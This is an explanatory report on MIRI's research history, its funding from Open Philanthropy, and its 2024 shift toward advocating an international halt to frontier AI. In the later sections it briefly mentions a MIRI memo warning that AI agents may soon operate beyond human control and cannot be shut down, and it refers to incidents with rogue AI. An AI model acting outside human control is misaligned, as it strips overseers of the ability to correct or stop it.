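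Savings are a weak basis for permanent growth. If MIRI had raised its budget to $10 million a year at the start of 2022, its target of holding two years' expenses in reserve would have risen to $20 million. Without new income, it would have fallen below that target by the end of the first year. A funder that reliably covered half of such a budget would have made it much safer. It is doubtful that MIRI wanted a budget that large at the time, because it was still deciding what to work on.

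The low donations of 2022 to 2024 are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Donors may have lost interest in MIRI, or they may have given less because it was not running fundraisers and anyone could see from its accounts that it had plenty of money. In 2024 MIRI itself was unsure how many of the people who had funded its alignment research would also pay for communication and policy work, and it warned that weak support would force it to "drastically change" its plans.

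By the end of 2025, MIRI wanted to expand its communications team of about seven full-time employees. It did not yet know whether it would hire one or two people or many more, and said this was partly because of funding constraints.

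## What became of MIRI's technical research?

Open Philanthropy's general support helped pay for two main lines of alignment research at MIRI. One was agent foundations, which Open Philanthropy's advisers had reviewed in 2016. The other was a programming-heavy project that MIRI started in 2017 and that became its largest focus while the grants were growing. MIRI's leaders gave up on that project as their main effort in December 2020, when Open Philanthropy's last grant still had a year to run. The agent foundations team continued its work at MIRI until it left in June 2024.

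### The programme that began in 2017

MIRI (2017) wrote in its fundraiser post that it was starting to explore new research directions while continuing its work on agent foundations. MIRI explained in its review of that year that the new projects relied much more on hands-on programming. MIRI later hired Edward Kmett, a prominent Haskell programmer.

*2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) gave a much fuller account. Developers build most modern AI by gradient descent, in which a computer repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers inside a neural network so that the network makes fewer mistakes. This produces capable systems that even their developers struggle to understand. MIRI was looking for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" that would be as broadly useful as gradient descent but produce systems people could understand and direct. It also hoped to work out how a program could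 carry out parts of thinking transparently, and to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into software.

Soares described the research's aims and working methods but not its technical ideas. The team wrote software, much of it in Haskell, to test its intuitions. It did not expect its algorithms to rival existing machine learning soon.

The team wanted "deconfusion", which Soares defined as being able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity. Even the best mathematicians of 1700 could not have said clearly what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, but a student today can learn the concepts that clear this up. Soares thought similar confusion remained about "optimization" and the idea of "aiming" an AI system at a task.

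He was hopeful about the programme. Nobody involved expected it to end soon, and some thought it might eventually offer a way to tackle every basic alignment problem on MIRI's list. It could also employ more people than agent foundations, because it could use good engineers from many backgrounds, while agent foundations needed an unusual type of mathematician. This helps explain why MIRI's budget grew so quickly in these years.

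### Why most of the results stayed private

Soares also announced that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the organization unless someone made a decision to release them.

Soares was partly worried about helping people build dangerous AI. He compared two kinds of discovery. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, so that the user knows how large an error could be. It makes calculations more reliable without making them faster, and MIRI would want to publish any result of that kind widely. Probability theory can't classify a picture by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. If MIRI's results were more like probability theory, publishing them might speed up the technology it feared. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind an insight would be.

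The other main reason was speed. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they avoided ideas whose consequences they had not thought through, and said they thought more freely at closed retreats. Writing for outsiders also took time, and Soares doubted that outsiders would get much from half-formed ideas.

He also listed the policy's drawbacks. MIRI would get less scientific feedback and find it harder to recruit. It would also struggle more to raise money, because donors would be less able to tell whether the work deserved support. He wrote that the policy was workable partly because money had become less of a constraint.

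Reviewing the new programme as Open Philanthropy had reviewed MIRI's earlier research in 2016 would have required access to private work. Open Philanthropy relied on earlier write-ups to explain its 2019 and 2020 grants, and those were mostly about agent foundations. Its published reasons for more than $10 million in grants therefore included little about what was by then MIRI's largest focus, though the committee may have known more from what MIRI submitted.

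In December 2019, two months before Open Philanthropy awarded its last grant, MIRI publicly reported "steady progress" on the programme but said it was disappointed with the concrete results.

### "Largely failed"

A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to make it their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the underlying theory was wrong.

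Part of the reason was the slow pace of the research. Soares thought someone might build AI with general human-level abilities before alignment researchers had finished their work, so it was better to drop a project that was moving too slowly and look for one that might finish in time.

A lack of money does not appear among the reasons. Open Philanthropy had supplied $4.38 million of the roughly $6.4 million in support that MIRI counted for 2020, and MIRI chose not to hold a formal fundraiser that winter because it had raised enough and its plans were unsettled. Open Philanthropy was left paying for another year of general support after MIRI's leaders had lost confidence in its largest project, though MIRI could use the money for its other work.

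Some of the staff left. Others tried to rescue the project or moved to different experiments, and many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory behind it. MIRI did not close its other research either. It picked out two pieces of public work from 2020 as the most interesting:

- Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" are a mathematical way of describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and its surroundings.
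- Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's "infra-Bayesianism" deals with a reasoner that has not even considered the correct description of the world as a possibility.

Both continued the older, more mathematical tradition. MIRI cautioned that its public work did not represent its research as a whole, so readers could not use these results to judge the failed project.

In the comments on the fundraiser post by MIRI (2025), an employee wrote that a large research push had been "absolutely the right bet" but had produced essentially nothing. The employee dated the push to 2020 and 2021, though the description fits the programme that began in 2017. They also called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk" for its time. These were personal opinions, but they suggest that MIRI wasn't keeping a large success secret.

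### Looking for another plan in 2021 and 2022

At the end of 2020 MIRI was considering whether to house a range of research projects, commit to an entirely new one, or carry over insights from the failed programme. None of these options led to a new main research programme. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI wrote that it had spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, while supporting agent foundations and the remains of the 2017 programme on a smaller scale. The agent foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI did not try to expand it. MIRI also helped set up a shared workspace for other organizations, including the AI safety group Redwood Research.

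MIRI put much of its effort into debate and writing. In late 2021 it published a series of long conversations between Yudkowsky and other researchers, including Richard Ngo of OpenAI and Paul Christiano, who had advised Open Philanthropy in 2016. They argued about how hard alignment would be and whether AI would improve fairly smoothly or in sudden jumps. Smoother progress would give researchers more chances to learn from weaker systems before they had to deal with dangerous ones.

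Yudkowsky wrote around this time that he could not see "a way out through hard work alone". In other writing from the period, MIRI said that it expected smarter-than-human AI to arrive soon and thought that nobody, including MIRI, had made much progress relative to what was needed. It also warned against giving up and against choosing optimistic assumptions because they were easier to live with.

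### "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky expressed this pessimism most starkly in an April Fools' Day 2022 post on the discussion site LessWrong, which announced a new "Death with Dignity" strategy for MIRI. He wrote that humanity would not solve the alignment problem and should instead try to die with more dignity.

The definition of dignity makes the proposal less fatalistic than it sounds. Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so doubling the odds adds one unit. Moving from a 1 in 1,000 chance to about 2 in 1,000 adds as much dignity as moving from 50 percent to 67 percent. Someone who followed the rule would still try to improve the chances of survival, but would not need to believe that survival was likely. Yudkowsky also warned readers not to take desperate or unethical measures in the unlikely hope that they would work.

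He was deliberately evasive about whether he meant it. In a question-and-answer section at the end, he first agreed that the post was a joke, then called it a preview of something he might have to say later, and finally left readers to work out what was true.

The argument was still going on when MIRI announced its change of strategy in 2024. A commenter on the EA Forum version of MIRI's update called the 2022 post a "fake" strategy update and a misleading resignation to death. The commenter later apologized for the tone but still said that many readers distrusted MIRI's public statements. Someone else replied that people usually found MIRI candid even when they disagreed with it, and that the post was "needlessly confusing" but not dishonest.

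The pessimism in "Death with Dignity" was almost certainly sincere, because Yudkowsky and MIRI said much the same in writing that nobody took for a joke. The post is much less reliable as an announcement of official strategy. In 2024 MIRI called its December 2020 update its last, so it evidently didn't count the post as one. Anyone who dates a formal change of strategy to April 2022 is probably reading the post too literally.

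### The agent foundations team leaves

In April 2024, after the turn to communication and policy, MIRI was still supporting several technical research programmes, according to its newsletter editor, Harlan Stewart. Two months later MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June.

Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team. AI had advanced quickly since then, and they increasingly doubted that this kind of work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus or keeping it at MIRI as an independent group with its own restricted funding, like AI Impacts, but decided that a full separation made more sense.

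Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" it. The process that led to the decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. When he wrote, he had been without a job for a little over a month and had not yet secured funding. He had opened an account on Patreon, a site where people can pay for someone's work directly.

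Demski also criticized the secrecy. He felt somewhat burned out by it, and it had never been clear to him what MIRI would do if a secret project succeeded, beyond an idea that with a good enough result "something would happen". He thought that working in private had slowed the research significantly by cutting researchers off from feedback. Soares had predicted in 2018 that it would speed the research up. Neither offered a measurement, but by 2024 Demski had several years of experience with the policy, and MIRI had already abandoned the main project that the policy was meant to speed up.

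MIRI's reserves were large enough to keep the team, and an independent group with its own donors would have cost MIRI little. A reader commenting on the newsletter on LessWrong asked why MIRI would want to stop AI development to gain time for research but decline even to sponsor it. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that MIRI still sponsored some alignment work and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves. He thought it was good overall that the team existed.

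Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the decision but never published it. After talking to the team, the commenter concluded that the researchers would be better off at an organization that believed in their work and let them set their own agenda.

### Where the researchers went

At first no such organization existed. Supporters set up the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) and applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers, but AFFINE received relatively little funding. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Algorithm Design* records a further $79,000 from Jaan Tallinn to AFFINE in 2025. Demski became a research scientist there, according to *Abram Demski*, a profile on the site of MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers.

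Demski did find support. In January 2026, he reported in *Understanding Trust project update* (Demski, 2026) that grants and donations had funded his work in 2025 and would fund it in 2026, and that he was raising money for 2027. He was studying when one intelligent system can trust another, including MIRI's old problem of how a program can trust an upgraded version of itself.

A much larger home for this research appeared in the summer of 2026. Jeremy Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that he would work at Resolution, a new nonprofit, with Garrabrant, Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni. All but Hänni had been at MIRI, and they planned to continue its style of research. Resolution aims to give people more confidence, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, that the system will be safe. It combines theory with experiments and uses AI to speed up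 both.

Resolution's only funder to begin with is Coefficient Giving, the renamed Open Philanthropy, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Coefficient Giving committed $108 million, with another $52 million if Resolution meets conditions on hiring and its need for computing power. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reported in July that Coefficient Giving's chief executive called the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet".

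The full sum is about eleven times what Open Philanthropy gave MIRI in general support. Coefficient Giving was willing to fund an organization that employs these researchers, two years after MIRI had let them go. But the team is one part of a much broader organization, so the funding does not show that Coefficient Giving had come to endorse agent foundations.

### What was left at MIRI

Late in 2024, a member of MIRI's communications team wrote in reply to a question from a forum user called Roko that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". MIRI also wrote in its year-end update that it continued to support some of this research.

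MIRI spent little on technical research in 2025, since its reduced research budget also had to cover governance work. During that year's fundraiser, the employee who defended MIRI's past research said donations had paid for alignment publications "in the past" and listed governance research and a book as more recent results. By mid-2026, the best-known members of the old agent foundations team were working together elsewhere. Any alignment research MIRI still did was at most a minor activity.

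### Did MIRI judge the field too narrowly?

MIRI concluded that alignment research was too slow everywhere, but its own record is a poor basis for that conclusion. Its largest effort went into replacing gradient descent, the method the leading AI companies were using to build their systems. Many other alignment researchers were trying to make those systems safe, and the failure of MIRI's alternative is little evidence of how likely they were to succeed.

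In December 2020, MIRI wrote that it had been pessimistic about most other proposals even before it lost hope in its own, and that this had not changed. It knew the alternatives reasonably well, since its researcher Evan Hubinger had compared 11 of them that year. He asked whether each would train a system towards the right goal, whether the system would adopt that goal, and whether the method could compete with less careful ones.

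MIRI replied to its critics that most of the field worked on topics unrelated to the core difficulties, or assumed those difficulties away. Soares had explained one of these difficulties in 2018 with an analogy from evolution. Natural selection favored people who passed on their genes, yet it produced people who use birth control. Training might similarly reward an AI system for one goal and leave it with another, and the difference might become obvious only once the system was very capable. If so, good behavior in today's models is weak evidence that the problem is being solved.

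Critics doubt that this reasoning applies to modern AI. Clara Collier, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book in *Asterisk*, argued that today's systems learn from human writing, which contains human values. She added that MIRI's conclusions had barely changed since 2008, although the technology had changed completely. The MIRI employee answered that MIRI's argument never depended on a particular AI design, and that modern training makes matters worse because developers do not understand the systems it produces.

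That answer is consistent but makes MIRI's position hard to test. If success with current systems is weak evidence, only theory or a much more powerful system could settle the question. Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted MIRI's theoretical assumptions in 2016, and MIRI kept most of its later attempts to build on them private.

People inside MIRI disagreed as well. Lisa Thiergart, who managed its research in 2024, thought research was still its greater strength in the longer run and wanted it to hire more people for experimental work. Gillen has gone back to agent foundations but shares much of the leadership's pessimism. He thinks the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and that delaying superintelligence is a higher priority.

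## Why did MIRI turn to communication and policy?

At the start of 2023, MIRI had enough savings for several years and no main research programme. By January 2024, it was telling supporters that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. Its leaders had grown less hopeful that alignment researchers would finish in time. After seeing the public react to the AI releases of 2023, they had also come to think that governments might be willing to stop the technology.

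### The argument for a halt

The strategy update that MIRI published in January 2024 contains an argument with roughly these steps:

1. AI systems smarter than people may be only a few years away.
2. If developers build such systems before they know how to align them, people will very likely lose control and die out.
3. Alignment researchers are very unlikely to solve the problem in time.
4. Governments could hold development back by agreement, and they have become more likely to try.
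5. Every other plan MIRI knows of has even worse odds.

The best remaining chance is therefore an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI.

MIRI later defended the first two steps at length for newcomers. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI will not stop at the human level, because computers have rarely stayed there for long once people found a way to automate a task. Go programs, for example, went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. The essay's other main claims are that a superintelligent system would very probably pursue goals, and that they would very probably be the wrong ones.

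MIRI wanted the halt to be temporary, and wrote that never building superintelligence would be an enormous tragedy. It thought development could resume once people understood the technology far better and could keep it away from malicious or careless users. Soares and Yudkowsky thought people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. They preferred to enhance human intelligence first, for example by emulating brains on computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people this produced. When readers asked why MIRI did not fund such work itself, it replied that it was more likely to encourage others to do so.

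The argument compares options that are all unlikely to succeed. MIRI wrote that its policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", so a halt being improbable does not refute the argument. A critic would have to show that some other plan has better odds, or that MIRI in particular could contribute more to another plan. The update does not estimate the odds of success for either research or a halt. If both are very low, a small mistake about either could reverse their ranking.

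### What changed in 2023

MIRI's leaders had been pessimistic about alignment research since at least 2020. In 2023, some of the staff became gloomier because OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better than they had expected. The models' performance made it more plausible that developers could reach dangerous AI with few or no new ideas. That autumn, MIRI polled most of its researchers on how soon AI with general human-level abilities would arrive. The median answer was nine years and the mean was 14.6, with one outlier at 52.

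The larger change was in what MIRI thought of governments. It had considered an enforceable global agreement so difficult that, until recently, it had much more hope in a technical solution. Several events in 2023 altered that view:

- In February Yudkowsky gave an interview to the podcast Bankless, and the reception pleasantly surprised MIRI.
- In March he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new AI training runs in *TIME*. The article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week, and Stewart noted that it prompted questions at a White House press briefing.
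- Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, warned publicly about the danger. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind joined hundreds of scientists and public figures in signing a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- In December Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, was one of sixteen people at a US Senate forum on AI doomsday scenarios. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened it by asking each of them for their "p(doom)", the probability they put on catastrophe.

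All of this is good evidence that people were paying attention, but much weaker evidence about whether governments would agree to a halt. The one-sentence statement didn't call for a halt, and three of its best-known signatories ran companies that were racing to build more capable AI. MIRI conceded that public opinion would have to move further. It had also aimed its earlier outreach mostly at technical people, so it may have been surprised partly because it had little experience reaching anyone else.

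The dates matter too, because MIRI began to reorganize before most of these events.

| Date | Public events | Steps at MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Bankless interview | Bourgon starts running MIRI on a trial basis |
| March 2023 | GPT-4; *TIME* article | |
| May 2023 | Statement on extinction risk | |
| June 2023 | | Bourgon's new role becomes official |
| October 2023 | | MIRI announces its new leaders |
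| December 2023 | Senate forum | |
| January 2024 | | Strategy update with three objectives |
| April 2024 | | MIRI announces a technical governance team |
| May 2024 | | Communications strategy |

The Senate forum can't have caused the turn, since MIRI had already announced its shift towards public communication. The trial in February is harder to interpret, because it may not have been about strategy at first. Soares called the change of leadership largely "an enshrinement of the status quo", since Bourgon had handled MIRI's daily operations for years.

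### New leaders and new priorities

In October 2023 MIRI announced that technical research was "no longer our top priority". Bourgon, its longest-serving employee after Yudkowsky, had moved up from chief operating officer to take over the senior role from Soares, who became president. Yudkowsky became chair of the board, which MIRI said reflected how much weight his views already had.

Soares explained that morale had been low for some years and that he had not seen many hopeful paths. Growing awareness of AI had since opened up "new social and political possibilities", and he thought Bourgon was better placed to use them.

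MIRI also hired Lisa Thiergart, who had worked in machine learning laboratories and start-ups, to lead research, and Gretta Duleba, a former engineering manager at Google who had become a relationship counsellor, to lead communications. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon disagreed about which technical research was promising, so the board gave each of them a separate research budget.

In its January 2024 update, MIRI set three objectives. The first was to make it more likely that the major governments would agree to a halt. The second was to explain its view of the danger to a broad audience, mainly in support of the first. The third, which MIRI expected to be a lower priority, was to keep funding a range of research, including some on alignment.

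### "Shut it down"

The plan became more specific in May 2024. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) stated that the objective was to convince the major powers to shut down worldwide development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

Duleba expected ordinary politics to fail because legislators trade concessions to form coalitions, and she feared this would weaken a strong bill until it was useless. She thought they would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understood that building misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their children. MIRI's main audience was therefore policymakers and their staff, followed by the advisers they trust, especially people with a background in national security. The general public mattered because elected officials want to please voters. MIRI also wanted to keep talking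 to technical experts, who could hold it to a high standard.

Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic. MIRI rejected the advice, arguing that many other groups were already taking the cautious approach, and that some of their staff privately agreed with MIRI but said something weaker in public. It also thought that audiences notice when someone is manipulating them. MIRI accepted that some people might dismiss it or stop inviting it, and that it was probably making mistakes as a newcomer to politics.

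Under the strategy, MIRI would not organize protests or build frightening demonstrations of AI. It also would not try to make Yudkowsky more famous, since demand for his time already exceeded what he could give. It hoped to find another spokesperson.

MIRI was blunter about the danger than about what governments should do first. In his *Written statement* for the Senate forum, Bourgon (2023) told senators that human extinction was the most likely outcome of building smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment. But most of his requests were modest, such as more money to enforce export controls and research on how to test AI models, and a senator who rejected the forecast could have supported many of them.

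### The off switch

In case governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI asked them to at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided to.

In his Senate statement, Bourgon described most of the parts without using the term. He argued that the most advanced AI is very hard to build without large numbers of expensive chips. A government that knows where the chips are therefore has some control over who can train such a system. He proposed a registry of advanced chips that would record their location, owner and use. He said Congress could also study how to keep powerful chips in large data centres located where officials could enforce rules, and could fund research on how to check whether a given cluster of chips was being used to develop AI.

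The most ambitious part was an alliance of countries that would put all frontier AI hardware in a limited number of large clusters and monitor them under the same rules, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Members would also restrict chip exports to countries outside the alliance. At home, a new office would license frontier AI development. Until it existed, companies could test their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the government's AI Safety Institute, which would have the power to stop a project that threatened national security.

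These measures are politically easier to adopt than a halt because a government doesn't have to decide whether MIRI is right about extinction. MIRI also thought they could serve as groundwork if a serious but survivable AI disaster later alarmed policymakers. But they depend on training continuing to need a lot of visible hardware, and they may have to be adopted soon. In a memo from autumn 2026, MIRI warned that AI agents will probably soon be able to operate outside human control, so that nobody could simply shut them down.

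### What a charity may do

As a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, MIRI may not campaign for or against candidates for office, and it may lobby on legislation only as a limited part of its work. It has much more freedom to publish research and inform the public.

MIRI described itself as "somewhat limited" by these rules and said it worked closely with organizations that are freer to do advocacy. The rules probably help explain why so much of its policy work has consisted of papers, briefings and model agreements.

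### Thiergart's dissent

Lisa Thiergart, one of the new managers, disagreed with the new priorities in a footnote to MIRI's January update, signed "Lisa". She accepted that a push for effective regulation made sense in the short term, but thought that in the medium to long term research was MIRI's "greater comparative advantage" and should remain a substantial focus.

She wanted MIRI to do research that would support regulation, for example by working out how a safety standard could measure whether a system is dangerous, rather than return to its old programme. She thought the debate lacked strong technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, that could persuade regulators, government scientists and decision-makers at AI companies. MIRI might be unusually able to supply those. She also expected more from influencing the companies and building a scientific consensus than from major regulation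 within one to three years.

Her objection applies even if a halt is the world's best chance, because an organization that has spent two decades on technical questions may help more by doing technical work than by putting communication first. Duleba's answer, in effect, was that hardly anyone else was stating the danger plainly.

MIRI soon adopted part of Thiergart's proposal, though she did not persuade it to put research first. When it announced its technical governance team in April 2024, the first two members were Thiergart and Peter Barnett. The team's early plans included studying AI companies' safety policies and possible alternatives, which was close to what she had asked for.

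### Objections from outside

Some readers welcomed the new strategy, including people who had wanted it for years. One critic predicted that it would probably bring MIRI little political influence and put people off technical research. Another, commenting on the update, said that MIRI's "giving up" had already demoralized many young people who might have helped solve the problem.

Someone who had also found MIRI's decision demoralizing, but was carrying on regardless, replied that discouraging people is right if a solution is out of reach, and that MIRI should not pretend otherwise to keep them working. This argument depends on MIRI's judgement of the research, which many researchers do not share. Nobody in the exchange gave figures for how many people had left the field or decided not to enter it. Several of MIRI's former agent foundations researchers have continued the same work at Resolution,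 a small counterexample to the concern that the decision discourages people.

Another commenter argued that MIRI had been overconfident since at least 2011, when it thought it could quickly solve alignment itself, and that it was now just as sure that nobody could. The commenter put the chance that misaligned AI would ruin the future at about one half, and thought that was more than enough to justify a pause. They worried that MIRI had tied the case for a pause to a much stronger claim. If alignment research then appeared to make progress, MIRI would lose credibility and might also discredit everyone else who wanted a pause.

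A member of MIRI's staff admitted that the claim was essential to their own view, and that without it they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention". But policymakers did not have to accept all of it. They could check for themselves that alignment was unsolved and that experts disagreed about how to solve it, which was easier to establish than the claim that a solution was generations away. This is a good answer for public argument, because the weaker claim can support a pause or an off switch, but a halt that might last for decades needs stronger support.

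Matthew Barnett raised a third objection in response to MIRI's communications strategy. He thought it was premature to shut down a whole field based on informal arguments and analogies. Several people at MIRI seemed to think that, without a global pause, the chance of extinction this century was above 80 percent, while he put it below 20 percent. He thought anyone that confident should be able to predict something distinctive about AI before the disaster.

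Defenders answered that the end of a process can be easier to predict than the steps towards it. Climate scientists can say something about 2100 without knowing the weather two months from now. Another participant pointed out that those scientists also make predictions for 2040 and 2070. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can also say where it will be before then. The defenders showed that MIRI need not predict every step, but this does not answer Barnett's request for some predictions.

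### Slow growth in 2024

One supporter wondered whether people MIRI had hired mainly for their technical knowledge could learn to do outreach. The first year was difficult. According to Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, the team had two members at the start of 2024 and hired three more by late April. It then missed its planned launch dates for a new website.

The main problem was the writing. Senior staff knew how clever readers tend to go wrong in following MIRI's arguments, while the new writers had experience explaining hard ideas to more ordinary audiences. Each group often doubted the other's approach, and by spring Duleba had concluded that this was a major obstacle to publishing anything. Some of the team were disappointed by how little they had produced, and Duleba stepped back from managing the team at the end of the year.

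Howe wrote that the team would publish faster in 2025, even when it was not fully satisfied with the wording. By the end of that year, the team had about seven full-time members, including Soares and Yudkowsky.

### The book

MIRI's best-known work is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares published on 16 September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die.

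The book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, according to MIRI. Its endorsers included the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the actor Whoopi Goldberg and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Some journalists called it essential reading and others dismissed it. The authors' interviews and other appearances drew millions of views. MIRI had spent far more on producing and promoting the book than it earned from it, and did not expect it to make money.

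By June 2026 readers could buy it in seven other languages, and MIRI expected German and Mandarin editions later in the year.

### Treaties and verification

The technical governance team studies how limits on AI development could work in practice. MIRI had planned to expand it from two people to between five and eight by the end of 2024. Aaron Scher, who joined that July, works on international coordination and on verification, which is how one country can check that another is keeping an agreement, according to MIRI's *Aaron Scher*. He presented a report by the team on the available verification methods, with the United States and China as the obvious case.

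The team also helped Soares and Yudkowsky write an annotated draft treaty, which they published on the book's website when the book came out. The team later developed the treaty into a fuller draft of an international agreement. MIRI wanted to show that a halt is feasible. A written text helps because critics can object to particular clauses, but it cannot show that any government would sign.

Another of the team's papers from late 2025 compares four ways governments might respond as AI approaches and passes human abilities. According to the summary in MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), a halt was the only response without an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. A reader who thinks alignment is easier than MIRI does could well rank the four differently.

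The team had six new papers ready for a workshop on technical AI governance at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. It also took part in the working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI. In early 2026, it offered newcomers an eight-week training programme. The notice *MIRI Technical Governance Research Fellowship* advertised a stipend of $1,200 a week.

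MIRI projected a budget of $8 million for 2026, with $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research, which by then was largely governance work. Staff costs were almost the same for outreach ($2 million) and research ($2.1 million). The outreach budget was larger mainly because it included $1.2 million for programmes.

### A wider campaign in 2026

In June 2026 MIRI announced AI StopWatch, a news service that publishes every day. It covers subjects such as jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction. MIRI hoped readers who came for the other topics would become more willing to listen to its views on the long-term danger.

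MIRI also published an op-ed in *The Hill*, a Washington political newspaper, urging the US government to lead a global halt. It produced a memo in response to the common objection that China would never agree to one. The memo collects statements by Chinese officials and other prominent figures in favour of international cooperation on AI. These statements show that China is willing to talk, but not that it would accept inspections of its data centres.

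By then MIRI had found other spokespeople, and the media appearances it highlighted that June were all by Soares or Bourgon. It also advertised a protest march in San Francisco and asked supporters to urge their political representatives to call for a halt, although in 2024 it had decided not to invest in grass-roots campaigning.

In November MIRI launched an advertising campaign with the creative agency Don't Panic, planning to advertise in cinemas and outdoors in New York. rcc (2026) doubted in *rcc's Shortform* that it would persuade anyone new to the subject. The campaign's film doesn't define superintelligence or explain why it would kill people, so it mostly makes an emotional case that extinction would be bad, which viewers already believe. Another reader thought it was fine, because plenty of people already distrust AI companies and have heard that AI might kill everyone.

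### How much influence has MIRI had?

Outsiders can't easily check some of MIRI's claims about its influence. In late 2025, MIRI wrote that its conversations with policymakers had become more productive than a year earlier, and that several members of Congress, whom it did not name, had said the book had a valuable effect on their thinking. It also reported that people in government and at think tanks had praised its governance team's work. All of this may be true, but people are often polite to an author they have just met, and MIRI was raising money when it wrote this. MIRI added that it was not yet clear how far any of this would lead to action.

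There is better evidence that MIRI has gained access. Schumer's office published Bourgon's statement on its Senate website. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Executive Committee* page lists Bourgon on a panel about AI and the command of nuclear weapons, alongside two retired US Air Force generals. In late 2025 a committee of the Canadian House of Commons invited Bourgon to testify, and Scher spoke about verification to a scientific board that advises the UN secretary-general. MIRI is the source for both of those invitations, but the institutions could easily contradict it. Representative Brad Sherman held up the book in Congress in January 2026, according to Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an anniversary post with the same title as the book. (So8res is Soares's username.)

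Access had not yet led to much legislative interest in a halt. On 30 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders hosted an online forum on AI as an existential threat and told viewers that there had been "no serious discussion" of it in the Senate.

Political support for limits on AI grew faster later in the year. MIRI reported that in June the AI company Anthropic supported being able to slow or pause frontier AI development, which is close to the idea of an off switch. According to headlines from the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, Trump endorsed an AI "kill switch" and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked for a way to slow down. In September, Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) welcomed calls by world leaders at the United Nations to rein in the race to superintelligence, but called for practical solutions to follow.

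MIRI had been asking for such things for years, but it is hard to tell how much it contributed. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) traced September's alarm largely to people inside AI companies. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic then put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for cooperation to pace the technology's development.

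MIRI gave a similar account of what started the global conversation, citing Coxon's resignation, calls for a slowdown from inside the industry and a series of incidents with rogue AI. Those incidents were roughly the kind of warning MIRI had in mind in 2024 when it wrote about laying groundwork for a later alarm. MIRI's clearest personal link to the events of September is Hubinger, who was a researcher there in 2020, when alignment research was still its main work.

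## What has been said about why the grants were not renewed?

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have publicly explained why it stopped funding MIRI. MIRI has not explained it either, and neither organization seems to have said whether MIRI asked for another grant after 2020. People around the two organizations have offered explanations, mostly in forum discussions in 2024 and 2025. The best known is that Open Philanthropy had become too worried about its reputation to fund MIRI. But the person who made that charge dates the change to mid-2023 at the earliest, about a year and a half after the grants ran out.

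### What the two organizations have said

Open Philanthropy last published its reasoning about MIRI on the page for the 2020 grant, where it wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as it had before. The cons were mostly its doubts about agent foundations. Those doubts may have counted against a renewal, but they can't explain by themselves why the grants ended, because Open Philanthropy had held them since 2016 and had still raised its support three times.

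MIRI has said slightly more. In its December 2024 update, it was unsure how many of its earlier funders would support its communication and policy work, but thought that raising money might become easier because the case for the new strategy was simpler and less technical. In a post a year later, it was still unsure how many past funders would help. Open Philanthropy had been by far the largest of those funders, but MIRI did not name it or mention a refusal in either post. MIRI might have written this way if it had not asked Open Philanthropy for money in years, or if it had been turned down and hoped to ask again.

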